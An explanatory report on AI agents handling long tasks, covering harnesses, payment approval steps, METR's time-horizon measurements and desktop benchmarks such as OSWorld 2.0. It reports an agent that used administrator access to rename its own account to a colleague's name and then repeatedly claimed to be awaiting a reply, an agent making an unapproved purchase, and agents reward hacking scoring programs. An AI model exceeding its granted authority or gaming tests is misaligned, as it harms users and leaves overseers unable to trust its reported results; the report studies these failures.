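# AI agents on long tasks: what they can do with computers, the web and money, and what goes wrong

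## What a long task is and how an agent carries it out

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that runs in a loop. At each turn the model outputs an action, such as a search, a click or a line of typing. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can go through dozens or thousands of rounds on a single instruction. It can also change things outside the conversation, for instance by sending an email or paying for something.

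Since the autumn of 2026, anyone with a phone has been able to get such an agent free or for a small subscription. Whether it is safe to leave one alone with a task depends a good deal on how long the task is, and "long" can mean several different things.

### Buying a train ticket

Suppose a user types: book me a single from Leeds to London on Friday, arriving before noon, for £60 at most. (The prices that follow are invented.)

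The harness, the software around the model, runs first. It assembles a text containing the user's request, standing instructions from the company that built the agent, and a list of tools, which are the actions the model can choose: open a page, click, type, run some code, or ask the user. The model reads this text and outputs an action, such as opening the railway's website. The harness opens the site and returns either the text of the page or a picture of the screen, which completes one step. In the next few steps, the agent fills in the stations and the date and presses the search button.

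The results include a direct train for £72 and one with a change that costs £48 and arrives at 10:40. The model picks the cheaper train and writes itself a note: "one change, £48, not booked yet, limit £60". But the next page has a £14 seat upgrade already ticked and adds a £1.50 booking fee, so the total is now £63.50. If the agent relies on its note, it will carry on because £48 is under the limit, but if it rereads the total, it will untick the upgrade and bring the price down to £49.50. Much of what goes right or wrong in a run comes from ordinary moments like this, when a new observation contradicts an earlier belief.

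Before paying, a consumer agent usually has to stop and get a person's consent, which is called an approval step. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this step for OpenAI's agents. The user checks the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card's details. After paying, the agent reads the confirmation page, notes the booking reference and reports back to the user.

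Suppose the page freezes just after the agent presses "pay". The user may end up with two tickets if the agent presses again, or with one they don't know about if it gives up. The agent should check the account's order list first, but it will only do that if it still has a record of pressing the button.

### Context, summaries and memory

That record has to be stored outside the model, which keeps nothing from one step to the next. At each step, the model has only the text that the harness gives it. The most text it can take in at once is its context window, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text that average a little less than an English word.

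The text grows with every step, and the model processes all of it again each time. If each step adds 1,500 tokens and the harness drops nothing, the context holds 45,000 tokens after 30 steps, but the model has processed 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 697,500 tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Eventually the harness has to condense older material into a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary omits unless the harness has kept a copy the agent can look up. For example, if the ticket run were summarized as "user wants a cheap morning train to London", the summary would omit the £60 limit.

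*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, separates three properties that people often confuse. Long context is a property of the model, and refers to how much text it can take in at once. A long horizon is a property of the task. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available in a later one. Any of them can occur without the others. For example, a harness that summarises aggressively can let a model with a short context complete a long task, at some risk to accuracy, and an agent that remembers its user's favourite seat may only ever handle short tasks such as single bookings.

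How well an agent carries out a long task therefore depends a lot on its harness. OpenAI (2026) began offering outside developers a ready-made harness that runs sessions, compacts context and handles recovery. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's test score therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and changing either can change the score.

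### Program interfaces and screens

An agent can deal with the railway in two ways. If the railway offers a program interface (an API), the agent sends a structured request and gets a structured reply, in which the price is a labelled number and a failed booking normally comes back as an error message. But the railway decides what the interface covers, and many businesses don't offer one. The agent can instead use computer control, working the site through screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. This lets it use almost anything a person can, but it takes more steps, and at each one the agent can misread a figure, miss a pop-up or click the wrong thing.

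Current products combine both methods. Meta's Muse has a browser, and according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* it can also build its own connection to a service that has a public API. OpenAI's Dots each have a computer in the cloud and can easily connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). A website's owner may not allow agents to use it, even if they are able to. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets.

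### What makes a task long

People measure the length of a task in at least five ways. One is the working time a skilled person would need. Researchers use this to estimate an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. They time people on tasks and relate agents' successes to those times. The other ways measure the agent's run by its number of steps, tokens used, elapsed time, or number of external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own memory and workspace.

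A task can easily be long by one measure and short by another. Buying the ticket might take a person five minutes and an agent 30 steps, with one external effect. If the user tells the agent to wait for the fare to drop below £40, the clock time can grow to a week with hardly any more work.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only its two external effects, the renamed account and the misdirected message, mattered. The paper also cites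 a much longer task, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. Repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long log may therefore only show that the agent had trouble, so counting steps in logs is a poor way to find out which tasks are demanding.

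Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. Wang and colleagues argue that no single number of steps makes a task long. They call a task long when success meaningfully depends on the agent doing any of the following over many rounds: keeping track of the current state, respecting dependencies between parts of the task, or recovering when something goes wrong. In the ticket example, the state is the £60 limit and the fact that the agent has already pressed "pay". Booking a hotel as well would add a dependency, because the right night depends on the train. The agent needs to recover when the page freezes.

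The second definition seems better for judging risk. Checking 500 web links takes more steps than booking a train and a hotel, but a mistake on link 12 doesn't affect link 13. In the booking, a wrong date at the start spoils every later step. However, a log alone doesn't show how long a task is by this definition. Someone has to judge what the outcome depended on, which is one reason so much measurement uses hours and steps instead.

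### Ability, reliability and authority

Wang and colleagues write a task specification as S = (G, I, 𝒜, B). G is the condition that must hold at the end, I is a set of conditions that must hold throughout, 𝒜 is the set of authorised actions, and B is the resource budget. A run is a sequence of states, actions and observations (x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, and so on) that ends in the state x_T. The agent completes the task if G is true of x_T. It completes the task within policy if every action aₜ also belongs to 𝒜 and the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. It terminates safely if it stops or hands the task back to a person in a way the specification allows.

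Suppose G is "the user holds a valid ticket that arrives before noon", and 𝒜 excludes any purchase above £60. If the cheapest fare that day is £72, an agent that buys the ticket satisfies G but violates 𝒜. The agent should instead report that no ticket is available within the £60 limit, even though this leaves G unsatisfied. A test that checks only for a valid ticket would wrongly rank an agent that bought the ticket above one that reported the problem.

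Ability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and one successful run is enough to show it. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds when it repeats the task under the same conditions. An agent that books the right ticket nine times in ten has the ability, but someone who used it once a week would end up with about five bad bookings a year.

An agent's authority is what the user has allowed it to do on their behalf. Technical access is a bad guide to this. The agent in the simulated company could rename accounts because it had an administrator's login, but nothing in its task authorised it to. Shops can't enforce the limits of an agent's authority either. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once an account is logged in, the retailer can only assume that the customer is the one buying.

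The limits therefore have to be built into the harness or the means of payment. In Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can let Muse read without letting it write, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small thing start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones if the user has authorised them before. This is a reasonable compromise, but it makes safety depend on how well the system identifies sensitive actions.

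The sorting depends partly on whether anyone can undo an action. Reading a timetable changes nothing, and filling in a form does no harm until the agent submits it. The user can cancel a refundable ticket in a few minutes, but loses the fare on a non-refundable one. The agent can't take back an email it has sent. How reversible an action is mostly depends on things the agent does not control, such as the railway's refund policy or whether somebody kept a backup.

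Developers can save an agent's state at a checkpoint and restore it when a run goes wrong, but Wang and colleagues note that the restored agent can then repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. Conventional software guards against double payment by attaching a key to each request, so that a second copy of the same request does nothing. This safeguard can fail with an agent because its model writes the request anew each time, so the retry may differ from the original and its key may not match.

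### From web-browsing models to Dots and Muse

OpenAI's WebGPT, of December 2021, was a version of the GPT-3 model that answered questions by giving a browser text commands to search, follow links and quote passages. It could do little on the web besides read. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of computer control, in which its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet received screenshots and returned cursor movements, clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, at first for US subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, and within weeks it had made a purchase that the user had not approved. *From Chat to Action* (Panero), an OpenAI engineer's summary of a talk, describes Operator as a bridge between language models and real-world interfaces, and groups it with the later ChatGPT agent. In September 2025 OpenAI added purchases inside ChatGPT, and Fortune (2025) reported that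 the user had to agree explicitly to each step.

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026, with a free tier, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later for its more expensive plans. Muse can fill in forms, book travel, send email and pay with a one-time card. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that it keeps working after the user closes the app and checks back before it sends an email or buys anything. The user of a Dot sets a goal and some boundaries, and the agent works in the background, according to Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, lists browsing, email and purchases among the things Dots do, depending on which accounts the user connects. The user must approve every purchase through OpenAI's wallet for now, though Constantin reports that OpenAI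 expects users in time to set spending limits and leave the buying to the agent. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. The best usage figures are for Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, as CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put daily use at about 25% of account holders, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That would be about 2.5 million people a day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT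 Wallet* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion people a week, but this covers all of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of them have a Dot.

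## Timed tests: how long a task can agents complete?

Measuring a task's length by human working time has produced the longest series of results. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses this measure to estimate agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. The horizon at a 50% success rate has grown from seconds to about a working week since 2019. Reanalyses have largely supported the growth rate, but the individual horizons are much less certain, and they come mostly from programming tasks that a computer can mark.

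METR chose to measure tasks by how long they take humans because that time strongly predicts which tasks an agent will fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, suggests this is because agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that people and agents can attempt on equal terms. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to at most 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity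 of AI time horizons*, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do the tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everybody else's time. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead.

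These times could be too short or too long. The speed bonuses shorten them, but METR thinks the times probably overstate how long an expert needs in everyday work, because the people it hires start each task without knowing the project, whereas a professional usually knows it already.

Next, METR picks a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the suite, for roughly a thousand runs in all, and fits a curve to the passes and failures. In a note of March 2026 on its modelling choices, METR gives the formula for the curve:

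p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and β for each agent to make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

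Suppose an agent makes nine attempts at each of four tasks, with these invented results:

| Human time | Passes out of 9 | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall by a factor of four. That corresponds to β = 1, and the curve passes through all four points. The odds are even at two hours, which is the 50% horizon, h. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallower curve makes it much shorter. With β = 0.5 and the same h, it would be seven and a half minutes.

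Real curves can be that shallow. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Somebody who needs four successes in five should therefore be thinking of tasks of about an hour, not a day and a half of office work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and the answer would depend heavily on the method and on any broken task. (Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives about 20 seconds, which is a good illustration of why METR leaves it out.)

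### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works or how long it can be left alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in 50% of its attempts at two-hour tasks, which could mean that it solves half of the tasks every time or every task half the time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. When an agent repeated a task, its runs were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running the agent again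 after a failure therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests.

METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it contains a lot of work. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. This is close to Wang and colleagues' definition of a long task, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

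The horizon applies only to the kind of task METR tests. In other fields, such as computer control, METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. METR rates each task on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

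### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR published its first results in March 2025, from 170 tasks. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* summarizes the main finding, that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the paper, reached 50 minutes.

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

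| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | beyond the suite's reliable range |

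The first five rows are METR's figures from January. In March, METR corrected a penalty term that had made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend for recent models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024, from 109 to 89. The newer suite lowered GPT-4's estimate and raised GPT-5's, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. So some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 depends on which tasks METR had available.

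By the time of Opus 4.6, the suite had too few hard tasks. To find where an agent's success rate drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four of those 14 reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally but finds the 14 solved tasks convincing on their own. That seems right, because they are direct evidence of ability, whereas the 66 hours at the top of the interval come from extending a curve past the longest task.

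METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated in February. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure "16 hours or more" therefore reflects the suite's upper limit as much as the model's ability.

### The update of November 2026

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. A new set of tasks, TH2, extends the time-horizon measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original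 suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024, so it doesn't indicate that growth has slowed or sped up. The one-week level also fits the older results. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, which at the new rate is a little over six months, or until August.

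Progress was still faster than METR's own staff had expected at the start of the year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours for software tasks like those in the old suite. A 40-hour working week is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, although the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones.

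METR has also begun to rely on evidence other than time horizons for the strongest models. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

The November results were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below". These statements seem to conflict,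 though perhaps a design can come close to METR's standard without being one that a researcher would use. Models have improved at designing evaluations but still do much worse at it than at coding.

One explanation is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, works well when software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If that is the main cause, the 3.6-month doubling should not carry over to tasks that software cannot check, and a measure based on automatically marked tasks would not show the difference. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by MIT Technology Review,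 welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

For many kinds of work, it would therefore be a mistake to use the published curve to plan what to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks inside those companies to make a related criticism of people who extrapolate METR's chart.

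### How far the results depend on the analysis

METR's March note tested how much the horizon of Opus 4.6 moved under other reasonable analyses. Most of them lowered it.

Agents occasionally fail very short tasks that should be trivial, and these failures distort the estimated horizons. The formula treats success on such tasks as almost certain, so it can fit the failures only by making the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, the agent's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across a range of alternative curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

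A handful of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks that the scores are probably genuine and that a few tasks can change the result substantially.

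The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

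In response to its own findings, METR says that nearly all these alternatives fall within the confidence intervals it already publishes. It thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and that the time a task takes humans is a very imperfect measure of its difficulty. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but a weaker defence of quoting "12 hours" without an interval, as most people do.

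A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found an error in the opposite direction. It accounted for failed human attempts, which METR discards. If five people try a task and only the two quickest finish, the mean of those two times understates how long the task takes the group. Including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

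This is because the formula depends only on the difference ln h − ln t. If every recorded human time were double the true time, every horizon would double too, and the ratio between two models' horizons would not change. Only an error whose relative size changes with task length can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, though this can't be checked with the public data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true growth is faster than the published trend.

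### An hour is not always worth the same

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, went after a different assumption. METR's formula makes the log-odds of success a straight line in the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing the line with a curve f that could bend:

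ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own ability α, but all models share f and β. In a fuller version, they also let each task be harder or easier than expected for its length. They tested both versions on families of tasks they had held out from the fitting. Both predicted the results better than METR's best straight-line model on all twelve scores, though some of the differences were small.

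The fitted curve is close to straight for most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. METR had also tried curves that could bend, but saw no benefit. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because METR fitted a separate curve for each model.

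This mostly affects estimates for older models. Those that changed substantially are for models from the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Horizons of several hours lie on the straighter part of the curve. The authors say they do not challenge the exponential growth, which METR did not build into its model, since the fit does not use release dates. But the flat stretch shows that equal distances on the chart need not be equal gains in ability. It also shows that another flat stretch could occur among the longer tasks METR has since added, which have very few human times to check against.

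Nguyen and Fithian note that outside software, the link between human time and difficulty can be weak over the whole range. METR found this for tasks about understanding video, and other researchers found it for a broad set of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a user would learn little from a time horizon about which tasks to hand over.

### When the agent cheats

All these analyses assume that an agent with a passing mark did the task. But an agent can also pass by exploiting the scoring program instead, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

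How METR scores cheating hardly matters when cheating is rare, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated enough on METR's suite that its horizon depended on the scoring. The invented agent from the earlier table shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it had cheated its way to a passing mark in three of its six failed runs on 4-hour tasks and three of its eight on 16-hour tasks. If METR counts those six runs as failures, the 50% horizon is two hours, as before. If METR leaves them out, the horizon is about three hours, and if it accepts the marks, nearly eleven. Longer tasks have the most influence because honest successes on them are scarce.

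No scoring rule can show how an agent would have done on a task if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure is best for someone who wants the work done, because a rigged result is no use to them, but it may understate what the agent could have done honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating would overstate the agent's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

### Tasks of weeks and months

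Cotra raises a more basic doubt about horizons beyond a week or so: most long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. Debugging one failing test takes perhaps an hour, and several people could not usefully share the work, because each step depends on the one before. But on a month-long software project, a team can write a design document, split the work into pieces and build many of them at the same time. If most long projects can be split this way, agents that can dependably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers and handing out the pieces.

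Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects also rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Splitting six months of work into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and could keep far more thorough records than a human team would tolerate. They have already built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

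A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring such tasks by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. A project that can be split among many people would then not count as difficult just because it would take one person a year. Testing this would be very expensive. METR managed to time people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and those needed only one person at a time.

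## Simulated computers and web search tests

METR's tasks are mostly programming, which an agent can do by typing commands. To test whether an agent can use a computer through its screen or find things on the web, researchers give it a simulated computer or a browser, then check the changes it made or the answer it returned. Agents now score higher than people on the best-known test of short desktop tasks. On longer desktop tasks, they get most of the details right but complete fewer than half.

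### An expense claim, from first screenshot to final score

OSWorld, released in 2024, runs each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset before every run. The test software sends the agent a screenshot, and the agent returns a mouse or keyboard action. When the agent stops, a script written for that task reads the relevant file or setting and compares it with the required result. For example, if the task was to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, the script might check the cells in the saved file.

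A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a successor with 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit a travel expense claim.

The run begins with a reimbursement guide open on the screen. The simulated computer also has access to an email account, a bank account and an old-fashioned expenses portal. These are copies that the researchers run themselves, and the names, dates and amounts match across their records. The receipts and e-tickets are in the email account, the charges are in the bank account, and some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier expense report.

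The agent can click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts, for up to 500 steps. It has to find the right account codes in the guide, match receipts to charges, fill in the portal and attach the documents. Partway through, an email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't settle alone, so it should ask the user. A second language model plays the user and has only the facts the researchers gave it.

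Scripts then compare the final state with a list of checkpoints, an average of about 27 per task. For an expense claim, these might include the account code, the amount and each attachment. The agent can reach them in any order. Ordinary code does most of the checking, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about things code can't check, such as whether an email suits its context. These questions account for about 12% of the total marks.

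The benchmark has two overall scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes an agent tested on it, gives the formulas. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. Researchers want partial scores because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. But the strict score is closer to what a user cares about, since an employer may reject an expense claim with one wrong field. In the expenses task, agents read the account-code rules and checked the bank charges, but then submitted claims with errors or missing documents.

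### Short tasks are nearly solved, long ones are not

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks. The human score is 72.4%, according to gentic.news, and the best agent at launch completed about 12%. In August 2026 the best agent on a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run, using only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

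This doesn't mean that agents are better than people at using computers, because the human score dates from before the repairs. Those repairs fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news, so people might do better on the current version. The test also no longer separates the strongest models. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, Claude Mythos Preview scores 85.4% and its successor, Mythos 5, scores 85.0%.

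OSWorld 2.0 spreads agents out more, but few of its published scores come from the same test conditions:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (best at launch, June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% | All 108 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | not given | Offline tasks, official settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | Offline tasks, with simulated delays |
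| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Reported by Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Sai and Fable 5.1 are from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, a software vendor. The offline set contains the 82 tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so the model's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra may not be a real difference in ability. The improvement since June is too large to be explained by such changes, because even Opus 5 scored about 15 points above the launch result under official settings.

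Agents with similar partial scores can have quite different strict scores. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus 4.8 on the partial score but had a strict score of only 13.0%. Opus was better at finishing what it had started, but its runs cost about $72 per task, compared with $25 for GPT-5.5. Dividing by the strict scores gives about $350 per completed task for Opus and $200 for GPT-5.5. These figures don't include the work of checking which tasks were completed.

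Costs and times have since fallen. Sai's runs cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored seven points lower.

Another recent benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, covers professional work more broadly. Its agents can use shell commands, program interfaces and web access as well as the screen, and only 34% of its public tasks have graphical software as the main tool, so a high score is stronger evidence about delegated work than about computer control. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November at less than a third of the cost, which would put it at about 64.5%.

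### Copied websites and live websites

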